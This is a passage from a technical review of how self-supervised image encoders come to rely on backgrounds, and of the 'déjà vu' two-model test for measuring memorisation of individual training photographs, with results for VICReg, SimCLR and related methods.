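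With a ResNet-50 and 800 epochs of training, these crops improved MoCo v2's linear probe results on all seven test sets. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 77.6% to 84.1%, and accuracy on a set of bird species rose from 22.9% to 25.5%. Using hand-drawn boxes gave worse results than ordinary cropping on three of the seven sets, although these boxes should have worked even better. Accuracy fell from 59.7% to 57.5% on food, from 59.3% to 57.7% on pets, and by 0.3 points on birds.

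Mo and colleagues attribute this result to the negatives in MoCo v2, though it could also suggest that an encoder needs the context. Hand-drawn boxes include many small objects that are hard to tell apart, and MoCo v2 has to push each of them away from the others. Its loss was harder to reduce and less stable with these boxes. BYOL, which has no negatives, improved on all seven sets with the same boxes, going from 22.0% to 28.7% on birds and from 60.7% to 65.7% on pets. The smaller ResNet-18 also did better on pets with hand-drawn boxes, even under MoCo v2. So the harm seems to come from one kind of loss on one size of network, and the paper's claim that hand-drawn boxes "often" harm contrastive learning is stronger than these results support.

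Mo and colleagues also tested giraffes and zebras, which often appear in the same picture. They gave a classifier one labelled example of each and measured its error rate as training went on. With ordinary crops, the error rate rose from 1.9% after 200 epochs to 8.5% after 800, with some ups and downs in between. With object-aware crops, it fell from 1.7% to 1.3%. The encoder that saw whole scenes got worse at telling the two animals apart while it got better at its proxy task, as one would expect if longer training follows a faulty objective more closely. This result covers only one pair of classes and one training run per method.

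### Crops that must contain the object

A milder change keeps the crops random but rejects those that miss the object. In *CASTing Your Model*, Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues (2020) trained MoCo with a ResNet-50 on COCO and required every crop to cover at least 20% of the picture's salient area, the part that a separate program, Deep-USPS, marks as the main objects. Deep-USPS counts as unsupervised, but Ryali and colleagues point out that it starts from a network trained with ImageNet class labels and labelled street scenes. The method therefore relies indirectly on some human labelling.

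The full method, CAST, adds a second loss. During training, Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate which regions of one view contribute most to its match with the objects in the other view. This loss is low when those regions coincide with the salient area.

On Mixed-Rand, accuracy rose from 30.4% with ordinary crops to 39.1% with constrained crops and 39.9% with the full CAST method. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that CAST makes the encoder depend less on backgrounds, but most of the improvement is better recognition of pasted objects on any background. Accuracy on Mixed-Same, where the background is helpful, rose almost as much, from 45.8% to 52.6% and 54.4%. The background gap was therefore 15.3 points with ordinary crops, 13.5 with constrained crops and 14.5 with CAST. The result is a little more favourable as a proportion, since accuracy was 33% lower on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same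 for the ordinary encoder and about 26% lower for the other two. Selvaraju and colleagues also cite slightly lower scores on pictures without the object, but the scores on Only-BG-T were nearly identical, at 12.59% with CAST and 12.62% with ordinary training.

The Grad-CAM maps rank the methods differently. Their overlap with the salient area, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 for ordinary crops, 0.24 for constrained crops and 0.41 for CAST. Constrained crops produced most of the gain on swapped backgrounds without changing this overlap. CAST, which trains the encoder to increase the overlap, added little to that gain. A map that falls on the object is therefore poor evidence that the encoder ignores the background.

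On benchmarks other than the Backgrounds Challenge, constrained crops alone raised the score on whole Pascal images from 66.9 to 69.3, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 46.5% to 46.0%. Adding the second loss raised the Pascal score to 73.1 and ImageNet accuracy to 48.7%.

Crops need less correction on ImageNet, because a crop of the usual size rarely misses a centred object. In *Crafting Better Contrastive Views for Siamese Representation Learning*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how much better cropping could still help. Their method, ContrastiveCrop, sums the activations in the encoder's last convolutional layer to make a heat map, draws a box around the active part, and requires the centre of each crop to lie inside it. It redraws the boxes four times during training. Because crops in a small box tend to look alike, it also samples crop centres more often near the edges of the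 box than near its middle.

With a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.25 points for SimCLR, 0.33 for SimSiam, 0.49 for MoCo v2 and 1.09 for the original MoCo. Peng and colleagues didn't run the Backgrounds Challenge, so these small gains could come from more varied views of the object as easily as from weaker links to the background.

On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Peng and colleagues found that boxes of various sizes gave higher accuracy than ordinary cropping, but accuracy fell quickly once the boxes became too tight. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety between the views. Sunagad and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which both views are cropped from the same rectangle. This never pairs an object with its background, but it removes most of what makes the proxy task useful.

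### Replacing the background

Changing the background avoids this cost, because the crops can stay as varied as before. Ryali and colleagues trained MoCo v2, BYOL and SwAV on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and altered the background in a fraction of the views, usually between 10% and 30%. They found the objects with their own version of Deep-USPS, which starts from a network trained with BYOL and so uses no human labels at any stage. They compared three alterations:

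- Removal fills the background with a uniform grey.
- Random replacement puts in the background of another picture from the same batch.
- Swapping does the same, and also gives the network a negative that has the view's own background but part of a random picture where the object was.

The swap tests what Robinson and colleagues' theory suggests about negatives with a matching background. It applies only to methods that use negatives, so Ryali and colleagues used it only with MoCo v2.

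They added the parts one at a time, this time using masks from a program trained on hand-drawn outlines. MoCo v2's ImageNet accuracy was 67.7% with unaltered images. It rose to 68.3% with random backgrounds in one of the two views, 69.1% with random backgrounds in both, and 69.7% when the matching negative was added. Grey backgrounds gave only 67.8% in one view but 69.3% in both, probably because MoCo v2 reuses earlier views as negatives, so a grey view is often compared with grey negatives. The encoder appears to stop using a background only when it is actively misleading, and removing the background from some of the views appears to achieve little.

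Mo and colleagues tried a similar change on a smaller scale. They trained a ResNet-18 only on ImageNet-9 and blended each object into a background from another picture, using ContraCAM to estimate where the object was. In another version, they pasted objects along their true outlines. The table lists their background gaps, in percentage points, beside those of Selvaraju and colleagues. All other figures are percentages.

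| Study | Encoder and change | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryali and colleagues | Training with labels, no change | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| | MoCo v2, no change | 81.8 | 70.7 | 11.1 |
| | MoCo v2, grey backgrounds | 84.0 | 76.3 | 7.7 |
| | MoCo v2, swapped backgrounds | 87.9 | 84.1 | 3.8 |
| | BYOL, no change | 86.2 | 79.6 | 6.6 |
| | BYOL, random backgrounds | 90.1 | 85.5 | 4.6 |
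| | SwAV, no change | 82.2 | 71.3 | 10.9 |
| | SwAV, random backgrounds | 86.3 | 77.0 | 9.3 |
| Selvaraju and colleagues | MoCo, no change | 45.8 | 30.4 | 15.3 |
| | MoCo, constrained crops | 52.6 | 39.1 | 13.5 |
| | MoCo, CAST | 54.4 | 39.9 | 14.5 |
| Mo and colleagues | MoCo v2, no change | 81.0 | 60.3 | 20.6 |
| | MoCo v2, blended backgrounds | 84.1 | 66.9 | 17.2 |
| | MoCo v2, true outlines | 84.5 | 72.0 | 12.5 |

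Results can be compared safely only within a study, because training sets, networks and classifiers differ between studies. For instance, the unaltered MoCo v2 in Mo and colleagues' study classified 44.9% of Only-BG-T images correctly, while the one in Selvaraju and colleagues' study classified 12.6% correctly (guessing would give 11%). One likely reason for the gap is that Mo and colleagues trained their classifier on the nine classes alone, while Selvaraju and colleagues trained theirs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

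Within the studies, every change of background reduced the gap, at most by about two thirds, from 11.1 to 3.8 points. Ryali and colleagues trained encoders with the same architecture, photographs and number of epochs but treated the backgrounds differently, so the backgrounds in the training pairs must cause much of MoCo v2's reliance on them. The evidence on crops is weaker, since constraining them reduced the gap by less than 2 points.

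An encoder trained on pasted objects may also do better on a test made of pasted objects because it is familiar with pasting. This would help on both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so it explains the higher scores better than it explains the smaller gap between the two. Ryali and colleagues also tested on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds, viewpoints and orientations. Training with swapped backgrounds raised MoCo v2's accuracy on ObjectNet from 14.4% to 18.2%, and familiarity with pasting can't explain that gain.

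Some other gains have less to do with backgrounds. Mo and colleagues' blending method raised accuracy on sketches from 46.7% to 52.2%. Ordinary mixup, which blends two whole pictures without regard to objects, reached 51.2%, so most of the improvement would have come from any blending.

Ryali and colleagues also tested altered backgrounds in two kinds of training that don't compare views. A ResNet-50 trained with labels reached 76.4% accuracy without altered backgrounds and at most 76.6% with them, even after 300 epochs. RotNet, which learns by predicting how far a picture has been rotated, stayed at 36.1%. The researchers suggest that altered backgrounds help mainly when training compares pictures for similarity, because the network can then match pictures by a shared background instead of a shared object. This agrees with the co-occurrence argument, but the comparison measured only accuracy.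 The network trained with labels also has a background gap, which altered backgrounds might shrink without changing the overall score. The RotNet test also used AlexNet, a much older and weaker network.

### Pairs from different photographs

Two views of one photograph normally share its background, its lighting and the particular object in it. Pairing different photographs of the same class removes all three links. In *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong (2025) assembled 29,359 such pairs by hand from 187 ImageNet classes, choosing objects in different settings. They compared encoders trained on these semantic pairs with encoders trained on pairs of views from 29,359 single photographs of the same classes.

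After 200 epochs with a ResNet-50, SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy on STL-10, a set of ten animal and vehicle classes, rose from 81.8% to 85.6%, and VICReg's rose from 85.5% to 87.0%. After 800 epochs, SimCLR's gain was 4.15 points based on the paper's scores, although the paper lists it as 3.75. DINO with a small vision transformer also improved after fine-tuning, by 2.9 points on STL-10 but by less than a point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

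The semantic-pair encoders could see up to twice as many different photographs, which might explain their advantage even if they learned the same associations. The same paper's experiment on dataset size allows a rough check. SimCLR reached 81.7% with 50 semantic pairs per class, or at most 100 photographs. With two views of each photograph instead, it reached 77.5% from 50 photographs per class and 79.0% from 100. Doubling the photographs therefore accounts for about 1.5 of the 4.2 points, and the pairing for the rest.

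The rest of the benefit is less clearly related to backgrounds. When Alkhalefi and colleagues removed every alteration except random cropping, accuracy fell to 24.3% with ordinary pairs but only to 64.2% with semantic pairs. Without colour distortion, SimCLR can match crops of the same photograph by tint, but this seldom works for crops of different photographs. Semantic pairs may therefore help partly by preventing this colour shortcut, and Alkhalefi and colleagues report no result on the Backgrounds Challenge that would separate this effect from reduced reliance on backgrounds. The hand-picked pairs also bring class labels into the training, so they show what better pairs could achieve but are not a substitute for self-supervised learning.

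Video provides different views of the same object without labels. Purushwalkam and Gupta trained MoCo v2 on pairs of frames at least 40 frames apart. With whole frames, the score on isolated Pascal objects rose from 70.9 to 72.2, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 30.3% to 29.3%. When they added pairs of smaller regions that a program had tracked from one frame to the other, the Pascal score rose to 75.9 and ImageNet accuracy to 36.5%. Two frames of one video often share a background, so separating them in time doesn't by itself remove the link between a scene and its contents. Tracking a region keeps both views on roughly the same thing.

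### When context is useful

An object's surroundings often help to identify it, so an encoder that ignored them would lose useful information. In Ryali and colleagues' tests, an ordinary MoCo v2 encoder recognised 74.4% of objects on a black background. A background from the right class raised this by 7.4 points, a random background lowered it by 3.7, and a background from the wrong class lowered it by 7.4. After training with swapped backgrounds, the encoder recognised 86.1% of objects on black, and the same three backgrounds changed the result by +1.8, −2.0 and −3.9 points. Although black is itself an unusual background and so not a neutral baseline, the ordinary encoder clearly gained more from a typical background and lost more from a misleading one.

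Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the images the encoder will be used on. Purushwalkam and Gupta's scene-trained encoder did best on whole Pascal images because Pascal, like COCO, shows everyday scenes in which certain objects usually appear together. Object detection may also need context. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders for object detection on COCO. Pretraining with hand-drawn boxes lowered MoCo v2's average precision from 36.3 to 35.7 and left BYOL's at 35.1, even though the same boxes had improved BYOL on every classification test. The looser ContraCAM boxes gave small gains in detection, and Mo and colleagues suggest that these boxes retain useful parts of the scene. These differences are all under a point and come from single runs.

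The reliance on backgrounds that Ryali and colleagues removed seems to have had little value for classifying ImageNet pictures. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose by 1 to 2 points when the background gap went down, even though those pictures have typical backgrounds. The gain was larger with few labels. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, swapping backgrounds raised MoCo v2's linear probe accuracy from 52.0% to 56.0%. A cleaner embedding may have helped more in this case because a classifier with few examples has less chance to learn which parts of the embedding to ignore.

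None of these experiments can detect an encoder's memory of a single photograph. The scores are averages over test pictures, so a link between one patch of water and one particular swan in the training set barely affects them. An encoder could have a background gap of zero and still contain thousands of such links. Training with swapped backgrounds still leaves many chances to form them. In the step-by-step experiment with MoCo v2, each view had a 10% chance of receiving a new background, so both views kept their own in 81% of pairs, and nearly every object appeared in its original surroundings many times over 220 epochs.

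## The two-model test for memorisation

Meehan and colleagues tested whether an encoder had tied one patch of water to one particular swan by comparing it with a second encoder that had never trained on that photograph. If someone can infer the swan from the water only with the first encoder, a general correlation between water and swans is an unlikely explanation. Their 2023 experiments used a face-blurred version of ImageNet and mostly tested VICReg.

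### What counts as memorisation

For a picture A drawn from the training distribution P, the probability of inferring a black swan from water through correlation alone is

$$p_{\text{corr}} = \mathbb{P}_{A\sim P}\big(\text{object}(A)=\text{black swan} \mid \text{crop}(A)=\text{water}\big)$$

Meehan and colleagues define déjà vu memorisation as a model retaining information so specific to one training image that someone can recover an aspect of the image from a part that doesn't show it. The aspect must also be something they could not have inferred from correlations in the data. It can be the object's category, shape, colour or position.

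They attribute a link to correlation if other encoders, trained on a similar dataset without that image, would likely make it too. Otherwise, they attribute it to memorisation. This definition involves a probability over many possible encoders, but the test trains only one encoder for comparison.

A more formal version appeared two years later. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, write an image as a pair (v, t), where v is the background crop and t is the object's label. They write μ(t|v) for the true probability of each label given the background. An encoder f has memorised the image if there is a predictor h for which

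$$h(f,v)=t \quad\text{while}\quad \arg\max_{t'}\mu(t'\mid v)\neq t$$

In other words, the predictor names the right object, while someone who knew every correlation in the data would have named a different one. Taken literally, this condition is too easy to meet, because a predictor that always answers "black swan" meets it for every black swan whose background suggests something else. The definition works only if researchers fix the predictor in advance, as they do in the tests.

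### Leaving one image out

The idea of comparing training with and without one example also underlies an earlier definition, for classifiers trained with labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how far a training procedure memorises the label y_i of example x_i in a dataset S by

$$\text{mem}_i = \mathbb{P}\big(f_{S}\text{ labels } x_i \text{ as } y_i\big) - \mathbb{P}\big(f_{S\text{ without }i}\text{ labels } x_i \text{ as } y_i\big)$$

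The test compares the probability that a classifier f gets example i right after training on the whole dataset with the probability that it does so after training without that example. These are probabilities because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can give different classifiers. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the first probability exceeds the second by more than some fixed value, such as 0.5.

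The same comparison works for background crops. Let a_i be the probability of naming the object in image i correctly from its background crop, using an encoder that trained on the image, and let b_i be the same probability for an encoder that didn't. The first encoder's memorisation of the image is then a_i − b_i.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out that this leave-one-out definition and their own can disagree about a single image. Suppose most photographs of tennis courts show a racket but one shows a ball, and an encoder leads to the guess "ball" for that court whether or not it trained on the photograph. Their definition counts the photograph as memorised, because the correlations favour a racket, but the leave-one-out definition doesn't, because training on the photograph made no difference to the guess. Kokhlikyan and colleagues expect the two definitions to give similar overall rates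 of memorisation for classifiers that generalise well.

Measuring a_i − b_i directly for every ImageNet picture would take more than a million training runs. But Feldman proved that the average of mem over a dataset equals the expected train-test gap in accuracy. (The printed lemma has the sign reversed, but the definition makes the direction clear.) For background crops, one extra encoder is therefore enough to estimate average memorisation, if it trains on different pictures from the same source. Its accuracy on the first encoder's training images estimates the accuracy on new images.

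### The link to differential privacy

Meehan and colleagues note that the same intuition is the basis of differential privacy, the most widely accepted formal notion of privacy in machine learning. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in O] + \delta$$

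To apply this to the swan, let O be the set of encoders with which someone could name the swan from its patch of water. The inequality then becomes a_i ≤ e^ε b_i + δ. Suppose ε is 1, δ is close to zero, and correlation gives the right answer 5% of the time. Training on the photograph can then raise that figure to at most about 14%.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers every image and every attribute. The two-model test is used to detect memorisation in encoders trained without such a guarantee. A low score doesn't establish privacy, since the encoder may have memorised something the test doesn't measure.

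Feldman cites results from 2017 in which training with this guarantee lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Feldman also argues that some memorisation is necessary for high accuracy. Large datasets contain many kinds of picture that occur only once, and a classifier that memorises the label of such a picture will do better on new pictures of the same kind. This argument doesn't carry over easily to déjà vu memorisation. A new picture with similar water may well show a duck, so memorising that one patch of water belongs with a swan has no obvious benefit.

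### Splitting ImageNet

The test needs boxes drawn around the objects, which ImageNet provides for only some of its images. Meehan and colleagues report in their appendix that 456,567 of the 1,281,167 training images have boxes. They split these images between a target set A and a reference set B, which do not overlap. Of the 824,600 images without boxes, 500,000 form the public set X, and the remaining 324,600 form a reserve, C.

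The main text of the paper gives a different count, about 150,000 images with boxes. This contradicts the appendix, since both figures refer to the ImageNet training images with box annotations. The appendix figure is safer to use because it is exact and the sizes of X and C depend on it. The smaller figure might leave out pictures whose background is too small to use, but Meehan and colleagues don't explain it.

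Each encoder trains on half of the images with boxes, which is about 228,000. A training set of 300,000 images therefore needs about 72,000 more from C, and the two encoders may share some of these. The sharing doesn't invalidate the test, because the researchers test only images with boxes, and only one encoder trains on each of those.

### Running the test

Both encoders train with the same method and settings. For VICReg, Meehan and colleagues used a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, with the original projector and loss weights, and trained it for 1,000 epochs with 1,024 images per batch. The encoder trained on A is the target model for images in A, and the encoder trained on B is the reference model. The procedure for each image with boxes in A is as follows:

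1. Cut out the background crop, which is the largest crop that doesn't overlap any box. Skip the image if this crop is smaller than 100 × 100 pixels, because its resolution would be too low for a meaningful embedding.
2. Compute the crop's embedding with the target model, using the projector's output. Compute the embeddings of all the images in X with the same model.
3. Find the 100 images in X whose embeddings are closest to the crop's embedding in straight-line distance.
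4. Take the most common class among these 100 neighbours as the guess, and record how strongly they agree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the reference model. This includes computing new embeddings for X, because the coordinates of two separately trained encoders don't correspond.

The researchers then swap the roles, so that B is the target set and A the reference set, and average the two results.

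As an example of step 1, a picture 500 pixels wide and 375 high might have a single box of 250 × 250 pixels that starts 150 pixels from the left edge and 75 from the top. If the crop can have any proportions, the largest one is the 150 × 375 pixel strip to the left of the box. However, the paper's illustrations show the crops as squares, so anyone repeating the test has to choose a shape. The size rule also excludes close-ups in which the object nearly fills the frame.

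These encoders output only a vector and have no decoder to turn it back into a picture or a name, so steps 2 to 4 are needed to interpret the vector using the images in X. If training has brought the embedding of the water crop close to that of the swan in the same image, the crop's embedding should also lie near those of other swans in X. The test therefore relies on the encoder having learned to group objects of the same class, and it could miss a memorised object that the encoder can't group in this way.

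Meehan and colleagues found that results were fairly stable for any number of neighbours above 50 and below the number of training images per class, which was 300 in that experiment. They chose 100 neighbours because their smallest training set had 100 images per class.

The measure of agreement in step 4 is the negative entropy of the neighbours' classes. If s_c is the share of the neighbours that belong to class c, then

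$$\text{confidence} = \sum_c s_c \log s_c$$

With natural logarithms, the confidence is 0 if all 100 neighbours are dams, and about −0.67 if 60 are dams and 40 are submarines. It reaches its minimum of about −4.6 if every neighbour belongs to a different class.

### The déjà vu score

To reduce the results to one number, Meehan and colleagues rank the guesses by confidence and compare the two models' accuracy on the top p percent. Written as a formula, the déjà vu score at confidence level p is

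$$DV(p) = \frac{1}{|T_p^A|}\sum_{i\in T_p^A}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{A}=y_i\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_p^B|}\sum_{i\in T_p^B}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{B}=y_i\big]$$

Both sums cover images from A. The set T_p^A contains the p percent of these images on which the target model's guesses are most confident, and T_p^B is the corresponding set for the reference model. The guesses are ŷ, the true label is y, and each bracket equals 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The two sets can contain different images because each model has its own ranking.

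Suppose, using invented counts, that A has 1,000 usable images and p is 20. Of the target model's 200 most confident guesses, 130 are right, or 65%. Of the reference model's 200 most confident guesses, 70 are right, or 35%. The score is the difference, 30 points. If swapping the roles gives 34 points, the researchers report the average, 32.

Suppose the target model is right on 250 of all 1,000 images and the reference model on 150. The score at p = 100 is then only 10 points, so a déjà vu score means little without its confidence level.

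Meehan and colleagues use p = 20 for most comparisons because the gap for VICReg was close to its largest there. Comparisons with other methods may therefore be biased towards finding memorisation in VICReg, since the gap for another method could be largest at a different value of p. With p fixed, the score can still show whether a change to VICReg's training raises or lowers memorisation.

### Results for VICReg

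Using the VICReg target model, Meehan and colleagues correctly inferred the object from the background crop nearly 95% of the time on the 1% of images with the most confident guesses. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The reference model also did far better than chance, as expected if backgrounds and objects are correlated, but it was much less accurate than the target model.

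The same comparison on a pair of networks trained with labels showed a much smaller gap. This is surprising, because supervised training explicitly teaches a network to give random crops the label of the whole picture, and those crops can easily include background ones. VICReg is trained without labels, yet its embedding of a background crop revealed more about the particular training image than the supervised network's did.

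The 95% figure can reflect correlation as well as memorisation. For example, a model can confidently infer a basketball from a background that shows a basketball player. For VICReg trained for 1,000 epochs on 300,000 images, the déjà vu score at p = 20 was a little over 30 points. If this gap is near its maximum at p = 20, it can't be much larger at p = 1. The reference model must then have been right on roughly 60% of the 1% of examples where it was most confident, so correlation could account for well over half of the 95% figure.

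The 95% still matters to an attacker, whatever its source. An attacker with the encoder, the background of a training photograph and a labelled set of public pictures can use the confidence measure to tell which guesses to trust, without training a reference model.

### Sorting the images into four groups

The score doesn't tell how many individual images an encoder has memorised. To estimate this, Meehan and colleagues sort the images by which of the two models gives the right answer. The counts below continue the invented example:

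| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target model right | Correlated: 110 | Memorised: 140 |
| Target model wrong | Misrepresented: 40 | Unassociated: 710 |

Two pictures of dams, tested with SimCLR encoders, show what the sorting is meant to capture. In one picture, the background crop contains a concrete structure typical of dams, and both models place it near other dams. In the other, the crop shows only water. The reference model places it near sea turtles, submarines and other things found in water, while all of its neighbours in the target model are dams.

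Photographs of yellow garden spiders fit the same pattern. Meehan and colleagues took the ten correlated images on which both models were most confident, and seven of the background crops showed the zigzag that these spiders weave into their webs. They also took the ten memorised images on which the target model's confidence most exceeded the reference model's, and nearly all of those crops showed only a blurred background. The researchers chose both classes partly because these classes had many clear cases, so the examples illustrate the groups but don't indicate how often such cases occur.

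For VICReg, the memorised group exceeded 15% of the images after 1,000 epochs. The misrepresented group stayed below 5% in every setting. Meehan and colleagues attribute the misrepresented group to chance, because the reference model can't have memorised images it never trained on. They reason that up to 5% of the images could be in the memorised group by chance as well, so they subtract this from 15% and estimate that VICReg memorised at least 10% of its training set.

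The subtraction has a firmer basis than this argument suggests. If the two training runs are independent, the expected shares of the memorised and misrepresented groups are the averages of a_i(1 − b_i) and b_i(1 − a_i). The products a_i b_i cancel in the difference:

$$\text{memorised} - \text{misrepresented} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[a_i(1-b_i) - b_i(1-a_i)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)$$

The result is both the leave-one-out measure, averaged over the tested images, and the déjà vu score at p = 100. In the invented example it is 10%, whether calculated as 14% minus 4% or as the target model's accuracy of 25% minus the reference model's 15%.

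An average of 10% could mean that the encoder memorised 10% of the images completely, or that training on an image raised the chance of a correct guess by 50 points for 20% of them. Since no image can contribute more than 1 to the sum, at least 10% of the images must have become easier to guess. The wording "at least 10%" is justified in this sense, but only for the images that Meehan and colleagues could test, which have a box and enough background. Extending it to the whole training set assumes that the encoder treats close-ups and images without boxes the same way.

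### One reference model is a noisy estimate

Correlation is defined by what other encoders would likely do, but the reference model gives the result of only one. Suppose that 30% of encoders trained without a certain photograph would lead to the right answer. A single reference model would then fail 70% of the time, so the photograph can end up in the memorised group even though correlation often suffices. Five independent reference models would all fail only 17% of the time.

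Kokhlikyan and colleagues found evidence that this noise is large. They trained reference models with VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO on the same pictures, and the models shared only about 40% of their correct predictions. Some of the disagreement must come from differences between the methods, so two runs of VICReg might agree more often. Still, the choice of reference model can move many images from one group to another.

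Noise of this kind affects individual images more than the average. A reference model will by chance miss some objects that correlation would usually reveal and find others that correlation would usually miss, but over many images these errors largely cancel. The difference of 10 points is therefore much better supported than a claim that VICReg memorised one particular photograph. Meehan and colleagues estimate that up to a third of the images in the memorised group could be there by chance.

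Swapping the roles doubles the number of tested images but doesn't solve this problem, because each image still has only one target model and one reference model. To list memorised photographs, a reader would need several reference models, and ideally several target models too. Kokhlikyan and colleagues later replaced the second encoder with predictors that need less computing time but introduce different kinds of errors.

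Near-duplicates would cause the opposite error, making the measured memorised share too low. If A contains one photograph of a swan and B contains another taken a second later, both encoders may memorise the scene, and the test would then count the image as correlated.

### One label per image

ImageNet gives each picture one class label, and the test measures only whether that label can be recovered using the model. An encoder could therefore memorise a swan's colour, its position or the boat behind it without affecting the result. Meehan and colleagues found such a case with badgers. For four background crops, the target model's neighbours showed the same species of badger, European or American, as the photograph the crop came from. ImageNet puts both species in one class, so a score based on the class label can't detect this.

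The target model may also have memorised details of images in the correlated group. If a background shows a basketball court, both models may yield "basketball", and the test counts the link as correlation. The target model may still have memorised which player was holding the ball.

The labels also affect the estimate of correlation, so the 10% figure depends partly on how finely ImageNet divides its classes. ImageNet separates many similar classes, such as breeds of dog. A reference model that predicts the wrong breed is marked wrong, even if it has correctly linked the lawn to dogs in general. With broader classes, some images would move from the memorised group to the correlated one.

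*Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) extends the test to more than one object per picture and applies it to models trained on captioned pictures, with the caption taking the place of the background crop. This version uses a training picture's caption to find similar pictures in a public set, then counts how many objects from the original picture appear in them. If the target model recovers more of these objects than a reference model does, it has retained something about that picture beyond what correlation explains.

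Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran this two-model version on CLIP models trained on 40 million captioned pictures each. The target model recovered a larger share of the objects than the reference model for some pictures and a smaller share for others. The first group was larger than the second by about 6% of all pictures. This figure is a difference between two shares, like the memorised share minus the misrepresented share, but it isn't comparable with VICReg's 10% because it counts any advantage in recovering objects, however small.

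*Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that the test for captioned pictures, which counts several objects, ignores spatial relationships and visual patterns. It proposes measuring memorisation directly on a model's output vectors. The same objection applies more strongly to the ImageNet test, which checks only one label.

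## What raises or lowers memorisation, and why standard scores miss it

Meehan and colleagues repeated the two-model test, changing one part of the training at a time. They started with VICReg and a ResNet-101, trained on 300,000 images for 1,000 epochs. Except in the comparison of layers, the scores below use the projector's output and only the 20% most confident guesses. Each score is the average of two results from a single pair of encoders, one for each assignment of roles, so a difference of a point or two means little.

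### Training time, data and network size

Memorisation grew with training time. The déjà vu score rose from under 10 points at 250 epochs to over 30 at 1,000, the number used in the original VICReg and SimCLR papers. A network trained with labels showed no such growth.

The linear probe's train-test gap did not grow with the score. Meehan and colleagues describe the gap as falling significantly in a caption, but as changing by only a few percent after 250 epochs in the text. Either way, a researcher who tracked only the gap would not have noticed that the encoder was memorising more.

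When Meehan and colleagues increased the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images, the memorisation score stayed roughly constant, while the probe's gap fell by more than half. They conclude that memorisation may be detectable even with large datasets.

In this comparison, the encoder processed every photograph 1,000 times, once per epoch, whatever the size of the dataset, so the results show the effect of adding photographs without reducing repetition. With web-scale data, repetition has to fall, because 1,000 passes through DINOv3's 1.7 billion images would mean processing 1.7 trillion. The flat trend may not continue even within ImageNet, since Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that released encoders trained on all of it typically memorise less than similar ones trained on part of it. Still, Jayaraman and colleagues measured significant memorisation in models trained on as many as 50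 million captioned pictures.

Larger networks memorised more. VICReg's memorisation score was lower with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 than with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and it also rose with size among vision transformers, though less steeply. This and the effect of training time fit Purushwalkam and Gupta's untested hypothesis that the weakness of earlier networks limited the harm from crop matching. Users may not want less memorisation, since *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* claims that it helps with later tasks.

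### Training methods with similar accuracy

The training method mattered as much as the training time. The table lists each method's score and its linear probe accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, measured at the outputs of the projector and the backbone.

| Method | Déjà vu score (points) | Probe on projector (%) | Probe on backbone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 8.0 | 54.3 | 59.4 |
| Training with labels | 8.9 | 55.3 | 61.1 |
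| SimCLR | 10.0 | 44.2 | 54.1 |
| DINO | 14.5 | 26.3 | 55.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 30.5 | 33.7 | 54.4 |
| VICReg | 33.2 | 40.3 | 55.2 |

SimCLR and Barlow Twins differ by only 0.3 points of accuracy on the usual probe of the backbone, but Barlow Twins' déjà vu score is three times as high. Comparing their accuracy would not reveal this difference in memorisation.

The test could distort these scores because it can miss memorisation when a model's projector groups classes poorly. DINO is the model most likely to be affected, with a probe accuracy of only 26.3% at the projector. But poor grouping doesn't explain the overall order, because Barlow Twins and VICReg score highest despite grouping classes less well than SimCLR and BYOL.

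The methods differ in their projectors as well as their losses. VICReg's projector had three layers and output 8,192 numbers, while SimCLR's had two layers and output 256. A longer vector leaves more room to keep photographs apart, which might make it easier to link a patch of water to one particular swan. But width can't be the whole explanation. The network trained with labels had the same backbone and projector as VICReg, plus a final layer that gave 1,000 class scores, and its déjà vu score was only 8.9. Meehan and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why some training settings lead to so much more memorisation than others.

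Serious leaks can also occur when the score is low. Meehan and colleagues used SimCLR encoders to reconstruct dams and garden spiders from crops that showed only the background. They found the five public pictures closest to each crop, averaged their backbone embeddings, and passed the average to RCDM, an image generator trained to turn embeddings back into pictures. With VICReg, the same procedure used crops of plain sky or water to recover whether an aircraft carrier faced the camera or showed its side. The researchers picked the aircraft carriers by hand from the most confident cases, so these examples show that such details can leak, but not how often.

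### The weight of the invariance term and the temperature

The weight of VICReg's invariance term, λ, is normally 25. Meehan and colleagues varied λ with a training set of 100,000 images and found that memorisation was strongest within a narrow band of values, peaking close to the recommended 25. Raising λ further reduced the déjà vu score considerably, with little effect on the linear probe's validation accuracy. Memorisation in SimCLR was also high within a narrow band of values for the temperature, τ, and much lower on either side.

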